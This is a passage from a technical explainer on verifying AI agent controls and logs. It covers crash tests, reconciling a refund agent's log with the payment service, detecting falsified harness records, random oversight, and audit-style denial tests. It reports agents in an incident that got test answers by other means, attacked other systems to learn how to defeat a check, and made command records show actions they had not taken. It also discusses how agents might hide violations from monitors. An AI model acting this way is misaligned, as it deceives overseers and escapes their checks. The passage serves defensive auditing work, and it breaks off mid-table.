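Beshane measured a much larger slowdown from making records durable. On another single machine, RuntimeGuard-AI handled 27,193 requests a second when it returned receipts marked "durable=false", but only about 242 when it flushed every record to disk first. The median wait rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The unflushed version was so fast that the disk accounted for nearly all the added time, whereas Oathpost spends most of its time on other work. Beshane measured separate components and did not crash a running system, so the figures are better evidence of the slowdown than of reliability.

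Janus reduces the overhead by letting many entries share one flush. Arslan reports more than 195,000 log events a second with 256 simultaneous writers, but warns that the virtual disk in that test may have confirmed flushes it hadn't made. A full decision took longer, with saving and checking each step adding a median of 5.4 milliseconds on an idle system and about 66 with 256 steps in progress at once. Shaw proposes shared flushes for Oathpost too, which would still satisfy the rule as long as each answer waits for the flush that covers its entry.

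### What other crash tests leave open

Arslan tested Janus for 72 hours, killing its log-writing program 81,033 times, and found no damage to the log's integrity. Janus can also copy its log to a second process that takes over if the first one dies. In a smaller test, Arslan killed the first process during a stream of writes, and the takeover lost one of 40 writes that Janus had already confirmed. The first process had saved that write but not yet copied it to the second, and the log still passed verification. A vendor's promise that records are "durable" may therefore cover a restart of the same machine but not a switch to its backup.

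Tracekit, which varies its response to an outage by class of tool, can confirm an entry either after writing it or after flushing it to disk. According to Shaw, its developers killed the program 30 times in each mode and lost nothing. They also pointed out that this test can't expose the weakness of the first mode, which is faster. Killing a program doesn't erase data it has already passed to the operating system, but a power cut can. A reviewer who reads that a log "survived crash testing" should ask whether the testers cut the power or only killed the program.

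### Whether logging should ever fail open

Some designers think a log should never stop the work it records. NovaFabric, a recorder for agent runs, follows the principle that capture "must never stall or fail the agent", as Arslan quotes it, and drops entries under a stated policy when it cannot reach its collector. One IETF draft that Shaw cites applies a similar principle to hooks that only observe an agent and cannot block it.

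Their concern is reasonable. In most of Shaw's 75-second fault runs, a 20-second outage led Oathpost to refuse between a fifth and a quarter of the requests. When the log's storage filled up, Oathpost refused every request until Shaw freed space, so anyone able to fill that disk could stop every fail-closed agent.

Requiring evidence can also leave an action's status unresolved after it has run. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested an agent system that won't mark an action as finished until it has saved the evidence. When Xu forced saving to fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved on Windows, and the same number did on Linux. The system also ran at about one-seventh of the speed of a simple fail-open version. Recording doesn't account for all of that slowdown, because the full system also guarded against repeated actions and could recover after crashes. A version that only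 refused unauthorised actions, and kept no durable record, was no slower than the fail-open one.

A log that fails open loses entries during crashes and overloads, and those are the entries people are most likely to need later. An attacker who can overload the logger could act without leaving a record. The loss may also go unnoticed. Shaw cites the builders of a gateway for AI traffic whose first asynchronous audit queue silently lost data in live use.

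Gap markers are a compromise, because the agent keeps working but the log shows where entries are missing. They suit an agent that looks up delivery dates, where an unrecorded decision does little harm. They suit refunds less well, because a marker shows that a payment went out unchecked but doesn't bring the money back. The shop could reasonably make refunds wait for a durable record and let look-ups proceed with a marker. If a log can drop entries without leaving a marker, however, a reviewer can't treat a missing entry as evidence that the agent never asked.

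## Comparing the log with a record the agent does not write

Even a log that records every decision doesn't show which refunds the payment service paid. The shop can find out by comparing its log with a second record of the same refunds. Accountants call this reconciliation, and a business does it whenever it checks its books against a bank statement.

### Choosing the second record

The second record must be independent, meaning neither the agent nor its harness controls the component that writes it. For refunds, the natural choice is the payment service's list of refunds, because the service adds an entry when it moves the money. For emails, it could be the mail server's delivery log, and for code changes, the repository's history. The operating system's kernel can also log every program the agent starts, which helps measure how much of the agent's activity a control examined.

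A reviewer should export the list of refunds directly from the payment service, because a harness that downloads the list and passes it on could leave entries out. The export should also cover the shop's whole account, since a list filtered to the agent's key would omit any refund that a script issued with a different key. The full list will include refunds that staff issued by hand, but the reviewer can usually set those aside by checking who logged in.

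Whoever compares the records should also be independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grades for how independent an audit of an AI agent is. In one hypothetical case, an agent reports on its own exceptions every month, which gets grade 0. The grade stays at 0 when the company's internal auditors have a second agent redo the matching, because that agent uses the same model family and the same connections to other systems. Two such agents would probably miss the same errors. The top grade requires a different principal, such as an outside firm, and no change of technology can replace that. A short program can do the matching without a language model, by comparing identifiers and amounts.

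### Matching in both directions

Suppose the shop's log for one month contains 1,000 refund decisions, with 940 allows and 60 denials, and the payment service lists 945 refunds. Someone who compared only the totals would find five more refunds than allows and might attribute the difference to timing.

The reviewer instead matches individual entries by the identifier of the call. This works only if the shop's software sends the identifier with each refund and the payment service stores it. The reviewer looks for a refund to match each decision, then for a decision to match each refund:

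| Log entry | Refund at the payment service | Number | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Yes | 930 | The shop approved the refund and the service paid it. |
| Allow | No | 10 | An approved refund never ran. |
| Deny | Yes | 12 | Nothing enforced the denial. |
| Deny | No | 48 | The denial may have worked. |
| None | Yes | 3 | A refund ran with no entry in the log. |

There are 25 mismatches, although the totals differ by only five. The 12 denied refunds and the three without an entry add 15 to the payment service's total, and the 10 that never ran reduce it by 10.

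The reviewer needs to check the log against the payment service's list and the list against the log, because the first check alone would miss the three refunds that have no log entry and the second alone would miss the 10 allowed refunds that never ran.

The choice of denominator also matters. The shop bought the control to stop refunds that break its rules, and 12 of the 60 denials (20%) failed. A vendor could still truthfully advertise 97.8%, because 978 of all 1,000 decisions had the expected result.

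The program should also compare the amounts and order numbers in each of the 930 matched pairs, because these can differ even when the identifiers match. It should match each allow to only one refund. If it only checks that every refund has an allow somewhere in the log, a refund that the service paid twice will pass both times.

### Following up the mismatches

Some mismatches will come from the comparison itself. If the shop approves a refund just before midnight on the last day of the month, the service may not pay it until the next day, so the reviewer should export a few extra days at each end. Identifiers can also change between the two records. If the three refunds without an entry have the same order numbers and amounts as three of the 10 missing refunds, they are probably the same refunds with damaged identifiers. The shop would then have seven refunds that never ran and none without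 an entry. It should still repair the identifiers before the next comparison.

**Denied refunds that the service paid.** The reviewer should check the effective decision for each of the 12 refunds before calling any of them a failure. Suppose 10 of the 60 denials came from observe mode and the service paid all 10. The failure rate for denials meant to take effect is then two out of 50, or 4%. For the remaining two, the reviewer should find out what the software did with the "deny". A hook may have returned the wrong exit code, a workflow may have ignored the answer, or an employee may have overridden it. The agent may also have reduced the amount and retried under the same identifier, so there may be a later "allow". Even one confirmed failure is serious if the cause affects every denial of that kind.

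**Allowed refunds that never ran.** The payment service may have refused the request, perhaps because the customer's card had expired. The client may also have stopped waiting for the decision, or the harness may have lost the approved call. The harness's execution record can help show where the call stopped. The shop should also check what the agent told these 10 customers. Before reissuing any refund, it should look for a payment under another identifier to avoid paying the customer twice.

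**Refunds with no entry** put the log's completeness in doubt. The reviewer should check for a gap marker, a database crash at the time, and a refund by staff. If none of these explains the refund, another program probably has a payment key. The shop should cancel that key and search the account's history back to the day it created the key, because a program that made three refunds this month may have made others earlier.

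The 48 denials without a refund are good but not conclusive evidence. An agent that can't issue a refund may be able to send a gift card for the same amount. The reviewer should therefore repeat the comparison for every other way of giving a customer money.

### Records with only one writer

Reconciliation is common in finance, but makers of agents have mostly not provided for it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 frameworks for running agents, nearly all of them for coding. In all 16, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The other three kept a log that the software only adds to, and one of these computed a checksum over its own log. A language model read the code and quoted a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and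 gave partial credit on the other, but no human checked this particular result. The survey excluded Claude Code because its source isn't public.

To test whether a hash chain would help, Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding agent, and made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had not written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

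SWE-agent's records were incomplete even without tampering. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs driven by GPT-5.5, the saved records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the records were missing at least one. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that contained several calls, 14 included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained.

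SWE-agent rejected these calls, so its record omitted attempts rather than actions that had taken effect. A reviewer may need to see attempts too. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. A reader who had only the records couldn't have known which ones were misleading.

### Whether a careful reader can spot a false record

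Dai and colleagues tested whether a reviewer without a second record could notice the errors by reading closely. Five coding agents each attempted 14 programming tasks twice, which made 140 runs. One task was to find out why a "dry run" option still changed files. Three language models then read the records, and panels of volunteers read samples.

The readers had to name the fault that the agent had been working on. For a separate test, the researchers changed one item in copies of 115 records by removing it, rewriting it or adding something that never happened. They refined the method five times, until a model that saw both versions could no longer reliably pick the altered one. The readers saw one version at a time:

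| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered copy altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

No reader found more than half of the alterations without also raising many false alarms. Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. Even Claude's false-alarm rate of 5% is a problem when altered records are rare. If 10 records in 1,000 were altered, Claude's rates would produce about five correct alarms and 50 false ones.

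Missing text was especially hard for the models to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude objected to seven of the 14 records that left out a reply and to five of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek objected to faithful records more often than to incomplete ones. The invented statement about passing tests was easier to notice, and Claude flagged it all 14 times. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that statement as the agent's report all 14 times.

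The models also overestimated their evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words. A simple program then checked who had written each passage:

| Reader | Share of its evidence it called corroborated | Share the program found corroborated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% |
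| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% |

Even the right-hand column overstates the independent evidence, because it includes tool output that the harness saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quoted passages came from material the harness hadn't written, and all of that material showed the code before and after the run, not the steps in between. So when an AI reader says a log is "well supported", that is poor evidence that anything outside the log supports it.

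### A ledger at the two boundaries

Dai and colleagues tested an alternative, a ledger kept outside the harness. Any harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so the ledger collects its entries at those two boundaries. A proxy logs every request from the harness to the model and every reply. The sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent works) logs every program that starts and every file that changes. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest entry. Another program copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, which exposes later edits to that record.

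A program divides the harness's record into units. Each unit is one piece of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. One check looks for units in the ledger that are missing from the record, which are omissions. The reverse check looks for units in the record that are missing from the ledger, which are inventions or rewritten entries. The reverse check reported the false statement in aider's record because the ledger held the model's genuine reply and nothing after it.

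These are the same two directions as in the refund example. The researchers used a program for the comparison because also showing the ledger to the model readers hardly changed how often they named the fault. The ledger and the query take only about 230 lines of code, and each record format needs another 15 to 26 lines to divide it into units.

The results depend on how much the researchers already knew about the records when they wrote the rules:

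| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records that the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Runs driven by Claude Sonnet 5, with each original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| New records from runs driven by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after further exemptions |
| Runs of three agents driven by GPT-5.5, with every rule fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
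| Two more agents under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The fourth test is the best evidence, because the researchers had committed all the rules before any of those records existed. One of the two misses was a failed test result that the record showed as "passed". It was the last output of the run, which the harness never sent back to the model, so it didn't cross the model boundary. Lenient rules don't explain the absence of false alarms, because the reverse check flagged all 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared each one with the ledger of a different task. The query reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

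The count in the fifth test includes eight omissions from an agent called opencode. The scoring program that the researchers had registered in advance couldn't read opencode's exported database properly and found only three of the eight. They found the other five by decoding the export afterwards.

### The false alarms and what to exempt

The 37 false alarms on the DeepSeek runs occurred because a harness legitimately writes some text that the model never sees. Most often this was the output of the run's final tool call, because the run ended before the harness could send it back. The researchers had exempted this output for one agent's format but not for two others. After they extended the exemption and added one for aider's error messages, one false alarm remained. They wrote some of those exemptions after reading the records, so the lower count is weak evidence of how the checks would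 perform on new ones, and a later test with fixed rules was necessary.

The shop will also need exemptions, for example for refunds that staff issue from the payment service's website. It should write these down before it compares the records, because a reviewer who invents exemptions while looking at the mismatches can explain away almost any of them. Each exemption should depend on something the agent can't influence, such as the login that issued the refund. The researchers dropped an early exemption for text that contained aider's error messages, because an attacker could evade the check by quoting one.

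They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false item to each of 100 records without being detected. The check caught all 65 attempts that used new text. It missed the other 35, which repeated something genuine from the same record, because it tested only whether the ledger contained the text, not how many times. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter version in which each ledger entry could match only once, except for repeated tool outputs. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but raised false alarms on two of 21 unaltered records from one agent. A refund that the service paid twice under one approval is the same problem, so the shop's program should use each allow only once.

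### When the harness misleads the model as well

A harness could also give the model the same false information it writes in the record. The model-side ledger would then contain the same falsehood, so the two accounts would agree. Dai and colleagues created this case with mini-swe-agent, a smaller relative of SWE-agent. In 14 runs, they added code that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record.

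In three runs no test failed, so there was nothing to falsify. In the other 11, the environment side of the ledger revealed the false report because the sandbox had recorded the test program's actual exit code. The check raised no alarm on 14 ordinary runs.

Reading the ledger could also do harm. The agent repaired the code anyway in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Claude correctly concluded from the harness's record that the fault was still there, but reversed both conclusions when it was also given the ledger, which contained the false result. Two runs are too few to give a rate, but they show why a reviewer should ask where the information in each part of a second record came from. In the shop, a ledger of model traffic would contain "refund paid" if the harness had sent that message to the model, even though the refund would be missing from the payment service's list.

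### Limits of a second record

A second record covers only what passes the point where it is written. In *Hearsay*, the environment's record held a program's exit code but not its output, and nothing independent confirmed the prompts that a harness wrote. If the shop's refund tool sent a web request from inside the harness, this kind of record might show no new program and no changed file, so the shop would still need the payment service's list. A second record also misses any action that bypasses it. To prevent this in the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues blocked every network connection except the one through their proxy, and no other connection succeeded.

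A shop that controls both its log and its ledger could edit both to hide a refund from an auditor. The database in *Hearsay* blocked edits and deletions by the programs that wrote to it, but its owner could turn that protection off. The best remedy is a copy that the operator can't change. OpenAI, which ran GPT-5.5 for the researchers, had stored all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and its copies were identical to the ledger's. For the two agents added later, it returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. An auditor who plans to rely on a provider's copies should therefore check early how many exist and how long the provider keeps them.

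The ledger has to store about 1.08 times as much data as the record it checks. The researchers' version stored 2.78 times as much, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each copy. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

A log of all model traffic duplicates every customer message, so it creates a second store of personal data to protect. The payment service's list is much less intrusive, because the shop can reconcile refunds with only the identifier, order number, amount, time and status. The shop could keep full model traffic for a short period, or only for agents whose actions no outside service records.

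The experiments also had a narrow scope. The agents did coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, and one research team acted as the operator throughout. The high detection rates come from comparing text that should match word for word. An agent that works for days across several companies' systems would leave records with different formats, clocks and identifiers, which would be harder to match.

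### Log analysis depends on true logs

People who evaluate AI agents have been arguing for more use of logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that most tests report only whether an agent passed or failed. An agent can pass because it found the answers online, fail because a tool was broken, or do something dangerous while completing the task. These runs get the same scores as ordinary passes and failures, so someone has to look at the steps.

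Kirgis and colleagues' main example is a test in which agents act as an airline's customer service staff. They used language models to search the logs of 13 agents for suspicious failures, then checked the results by hand. They found that 25 of the test's 50 tasks were faulty: nine contradicted the airline policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also showed that customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy, for example by giving an improper refund, about four times as often as they persuaded Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two had similar scores.

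Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections. They agree that better-designed tests would help, but argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. They also agree that outcomes matter, but a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a lucky or reckless success predicts that poorly. Finally, they concede that models make mistakes when reading logs, but argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the whole task.

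All of this assumes that the logs are accurate. Kirgis and colleagues require that the harness leave out no significant part of the run, but they leave the evaluator to confirm this, and *Hearsay* shows how hard it is to confirm from the log alone. The SWE-agent fault would distort the kind of analysis that Kirgis and colleagues recommend. They list faulty tool use as one reason for low scores, and in some studies it accounted for more than half of failed tasks. SWE-agent omits from its record the calls it rejected as faulty, so an evaluator who counted such errors would find too few.

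The two papers are compatible. Log analysis can explain why an agent did something, which a list of payments can't. Reconciliation can show whether the log is complete enough to analyse, and it is best done first because careful reading is expensive. In the summer of 2026, outside investigators examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read them. The team still had doubts about whether the models had read the transcripts correctly.

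### Random checks and agents that hide their actions

A computer can match 945 refunds in seconds, so the shop can check them all. Other checks, such as comparing a refund with photographs of the broken lamp, need a person, so the shop can do them for only a sample. If it picks 50 of the 945 refunds at random, there is about a 56% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 15 refunds without an allow, and about a 15% chance that it includes at least one of the three refunds with no log entry.

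Random checks might also discourage misconduct, even when they miss most of it. Gans and Holden (2026) analyse this with an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*. In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one, for instance by rewriting its command history. The provider that trains the agent commits to choosing checks at random and sets the penalty for misconduct. The agent knows the odds and does whatever its training objective rewards most.

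In this model, rare checks can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out in advance whether a check will take place.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

The reasoning rests on a simple ratio:

`minimum chance of a check = (net gain from the violation ÷ chance that a check detects it) ÷ penalty`

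The net gain is what the agent gains from a violation minus what it loses by hiding it, and the provider has to use the violation with the largest bracketed ratio. As an invented example, suppose the net gain is 10 points and a check would detect the hidden violation half the time, so the ratio is 10/0.5 = 20. With a penalty of 40 points, the provider must check half of all runs, but with a penalty of 400 it needs to check only 5%. If the agent can erase all the evidence and still have a net gain, the chance of detection falls to zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and no penalty or number of checks is enough. The provider then has to protect the evidence, make hiding it harder, or reduce the gain from breaking the rules.

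In the model, more checks can also make the remaining violations harder to find. Agents that the checks don't deter have more reason to hide what they do, so the share of them that gets caught may fall. If a company tightens its checks and finds fewer mismatches, agents may be committing fewer violations or hiding them better. Rare checks with heavy penalties are the most vulnerable if an agent can put effort into learning which runs the provider will check, because that information is worth more to the agent.

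Gans and Holden apply these conditions to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents were supposed to obtain answers by exploiting particular weaknesses in a test system, but many had already got them by other means. These agents expected a check on their methods and kept attacking other systems to find out how to defeat it, although OpenAI's grader made no such check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents also developed ways to make a record of commands show actions they hadn't taken. The evidence of the main violation survived, but Gans and Holden identify other failures. Most of the tasks the agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, honest stopping earned nothing, and the worst penalty the agents expected was to lose credit for the task, so cheating was never worse than giving up. OpenAI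 had also settled on its grader in advance, which made the grader worth investigating.

This is a theory illustrated by one incident, and it doesn't measure how agents respond to audits. It assumes that a penalty in training changes what the agent prefers, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not. The shop is in a weaker position than the provider in their model, because it doesn't train its agent and can't impose a penalty that matters to the agent. The conditions about evidence and timing still apply, so the shop should take its evidence from the payment service, where the agent can't edit it, and choose which refunds to examine only after the service has paid them. It should also draw a separate sample from the log, because a sample of payments will never include an approved refund that was never paid.

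## Testing whether controls stop what they report stopping

When the shop compared a month of its records, 48 denied refunds had no matching payment. The control may have blocked them, or the agent may have given up after each "deny" when the software would have paid if it had gone ahead. Some of the shop's rules may also not have applied to any request that month. To test a rule, the shop can send a harmless refund request that the policy must deny, then check whether the payment service paid it. If it did, the control failed, even if the log records a denial.

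### Design and operation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies in the United States. Under its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, an auditor tests a control's design separately from its operation. The design is effective if the control would achieve its purpose when people operate it as prescribed, and the operation is effective if the control actually works that way.

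If the shop's $300 limit covers refunds but not gift cards, the fault is in the design, and the shop needs a new rule. Rewriting the policy won't help if the service pays a $400 refund that the policy denied, because that fault is in the operation.

An auditor who finds no errors in a company's accounts still can't conclude that a particular control works. According to the PCAOB, the auditor has to test the control directly, although clean accounts can influence how much testing is necessary. Similarly, the shop can use a clean reconciliation to help decide how much to test a control, but not to conclude that the control works.

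The PCAOB also ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. The right-hand column applies the ranking to an agent's control:

| Kind of test, weakest first | Equivalent for an agent's control |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asking the vendor whether the control blocks forbidden calls |
| Observation | Watching the operator demonstrate a blocked call |
| Inspection of documents | Reading the policy, the settings and the log |
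| Re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again | Sending a forbidden call and checking the target |

The PCAOB never accepts inquiry alone as enough evidence. It requires less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does, so a single forbidden refund that the service paid can be enough to show that the control doesn't work. The result still matters even though the money went to the shop's own test account, because under the PCAOB's rules the severity of a fault depends on the harm it could reasonably cause, not on whether the harm has happened.

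### Choosing and sending the test calls

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) includes a sample test in which a user who may only view records asks an agent to delete record 123. The test passes if the control returns "denied" for a suitable reason and the log contains a matching entry. It doesn't check whether record 123 still exists, so a control in observe mode could pass even if the agent deleted the record.

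The shop needs at least one forbidden call for each rule, and it should send each one through every interception place it relies on, such as a wrapper or a network proxy. Each call should break only one rule. If a test refund is both too large and too late, either rule could block it, so the other might be broken without anyone noticing. Values just past a limit are the most informative:

| Test refund | Expected result | Purpose |
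|---|---|---|
| $301, delivered 5 days ago | Denied, no payment | Tests the $300 limit |
| $300, delivered 5 days ago | Allowed, one payment | Shows that the limit doesn't block permitted refunds |
| $50, delivered 31 days ago | Denied, no payment | Tests the 30-day rule |
| $50, delivered 30 days ago | Allowed, one payment | Shows that the rule doesn't block permitted refunds |
| Minus $400, delivered 5 days ago | Denied, no payment or charge | Tests an amount that is technically below $300 |

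In a PCAOB example similar to the last row, a control designed for a file of positive amounts stops being effective once negative amounts appear in the file.

Testing calls that should succeed is as important as testing forbidden ones, because a control that blocked everything would pass every denial test. Those tests would also pass if the test program had lost its network connection. Once a permitted refund has gone through by the same route and appeared in the payment service's list, the absence of a forbidden refund from that list is evidence that the control blocked it.

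To test a control, the tester should feed a prepared tool call into the harness rather than ask the agent to make one. If the tester asks the agent to refund $301 and the model declines, no call reaches the control, so the control isn't tested. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) replayed fixed actions through real harnesses in *guardscope*, a system for measuring which actions a control examines. Before each run, they sent one action that the policy had to deny. The run went ahead only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal, because a control can be running without enforcing anything yet.

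The test should run in the live configuration, with the same policy version, role, mode, fail-open setting and software as real refunds. A payment service's practice mode may use another key or web address, so a rule tied to the live address might not apply there. The shop can place a few orders with its own card, so that any refund the control fails to block goes back to the shop. For an irreversible action, such as deleting a customer's record, the shop can create a dummy record to delete instead. Test calls need a label that the policy doesn't read, so that staff can identify them in the next reconciliation.

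The tester should wait as long as a real refund might take, then export the payment service's list of payments and count the test's payments and log entries. A successful denial leaves no payment and one log entry that names the right rule. If there is neither a payment nor an entry, something other than the policy may have stopped the call, or the call may never have left the test program.

Counting permitted calls also matters. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested a control that passes an agent's requests to outside suppliers. They kept a separate record of what each supplier did so they could detect repeated actions even when the reply was "ok". In each of 60 trials, they killed the control's process at a chosen moment, restarted it and reversed its order of preference for two suppliers. All 60 trials eventually reported success, but in 25 the action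 had happened twice.

In 20 of those 25 trials, the control had kept its list of earlier calls only in memory and lost it in the crash. In the other five, the control resent the request to the right supplier, which didn't recognise it as a repeat. The trials used scripted requests, simulated suppliers and deliberately awkward conditions, so 25 in 60 isn't a rate to expect in practice. For the shop, the equivalent would be paying one permitted refund twice while the control's replies reported only success.

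The PCAOB lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the company has effective controls over changes to its software and the auditor verifies that the tested control hasn't changed. The auditor must also consider the files and settings on which the control depends, and repeat the full test after a suitable period. An agent's control depends on many such settings, and a new policy version, a renamed tool, an updated harness or a switch to observe mode could each stop it from working. The shop should therefore run all the tests again after any such change. Rerunning a few dozen calls takes little effort once someone has written them.

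The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. A shop that always tests with a $301 refund would miss a fault that affects only some products or currencies.

### How much a clean result shows

Suppose the shop sends 300 forbidden refunds and the service pays none. The control might still fail occasionally. If it lets through a forbidden call with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that all n tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

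`(1 − p)^n = 0.05`

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

`p ≈ 3/n`

Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives this derivation of what statisticians call the rule of three. It works well except for very small numbers of tests:

| Clean tests | Upper bound from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
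|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

So 300 clean denials are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1%. If the rate were 1%, a clean set of 300 tests would occur only about one time in 20. If the shop's agent attempted 60 forbidden refunds a month, a 1% rate would let through about seven a year. The shop might accept that rate for refunds but not for deletions of customer accounts.

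Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who reported no deaths, or even no complications, in a series of operations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical studies, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Similarly, the shop's 300 "denied" entries count as 300 clean tests only if someone checked that the service paid none of them.

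If one of the 300 refunds gets through, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. The bound then matters little, because the shop has a specific failure to investigate, and its cause may affect every call of that kind.

### When 300 tests count as five

The rule of three assumes that each test has an independent chance of revealing a failure. Repeating one request 300 times doesn't meet that assumption, because software in the same state usually responds to the same input in the same way. Waghmare and Sufi ran each simulated fault with 50 variations of the request, and warn that "Fifty payload variants are not fifty distinct failure mechanisms."

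Failures that cluster in time are a bigger problem. Suppose the refund agent is set to fail open, and the decision point is down for one stretch of about seven hours a month, or 1% of the time. The service pays every forbidden refund sent during the outage and none at any other time. If the shop sends all 300 tests within a few minutes, the chance that they all miss the outage is about 99%. If it sends them at random times throughout the month, the chance falls to about 5%. When no test finds a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in both cases, but only the random timing justifies it.

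Even randomly timed tests provide little evidence about how the control behaves in other outages, which may have different causes. As in the crash tests of Oathpost, the number of outages tested matters more here than the number of calls. If the control did not fail in any of five outages, the upper bound on the share of outages in which it fails would still be about 45%.

Configuration changes have a similar effect. If someone puts the refund agent into observe mode on Tuesday, no denial takes effect until someone else notices, even though all 300 tests passed on Monday.

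The shop should therefore run its routine tests at random times, retest after each change, and deliberately cause a few outages. For example, it could stop the decision point during a quiet hour, send a forbidden refund and see whether the service pays it. A vendor's crash tests may miss this case, as Shaw's did.

### Checking that the tests can detect a fault

Denial tests are more convincing once they have caught a known fault. In mutation testing, the tester makes one small change to the software, such as deleting a check, and runs the tests again. If every test still passes, the tests can't detect that fault.

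Waghmare and Sufi's control passed all 43 of their tests. When they removed the code that enforces denials, four tests failed and the other 39 still passed. Those 39 tests alone would not have shown that the control had stopped enforcing denials.

Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, studied tests for software that keeps an agent's chat sessions up to date. Their 11 checks met the usual standard because a correct version of the software passed them all and a version with many faults failed most of them. But a version that no longer recognised repeated events also passed, because another safeguard happened to hide the fault.

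The researchers added a twelfth check and froze the set. A reader who had designed none of the test inputs then specified 10 new faults, and the checks caught five. Three of the missed faults didn't change the code's behavior on any test input, so stricter checks on the same inputs couldn't have caught them. The other two corrupted internal data that no check examined.

Xu and Tao then wrote five new inputs and correctly predicted which of the missed faults each would expose. This shows that they understood the gaps, but not that the improved set would catch every new fault. The software was a small artificial example that didn't control access to anything, and the reader deliberately chose difficult faults. The 50% detection rate therefore doesn't carry over to an agent's control, although the causes of the missed faults probably do.

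The shop can try the same exercise on a copy of its system:

| Deliberate fault | Test that catches it | Test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit from $300 to $3,000 | A refund of $301 | A refund of $5,000 |
| Delete the 30-day rule | A $50 refund after 31 days | A $400 refund after 31 days |
| Switch to observe mode | Any forbidden refund, if the tester checks the payment service | The same refund, if the tester looks only for "denied" in the log |

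Tests of how several agents work together can have the same weakness as tests that look only at the log. According to *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), some faults trigger a forbidden call without changing the record of how the agents coordinated, so a test that examines only that record will miss them.

### One policy tested at four places

An organisation that writes one policy usually expects it to have the same effect wherever the control intercepts a call. Shaw checked whether this was true of Oathpost with differential testing, which gives the same input to several systems that should behave alike and compares the results. Shaw sent 1,540 requests through the client library and tried to send the same requests through the other three places where calls are intercepted. A program generated most of the requests, using unusual values and combinations. A recorder captured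 what each place sent to the decision point.

| Interception place | Requests compared with the client library | Different results | Requests it could not carry | Of these, due only to the test set-up |
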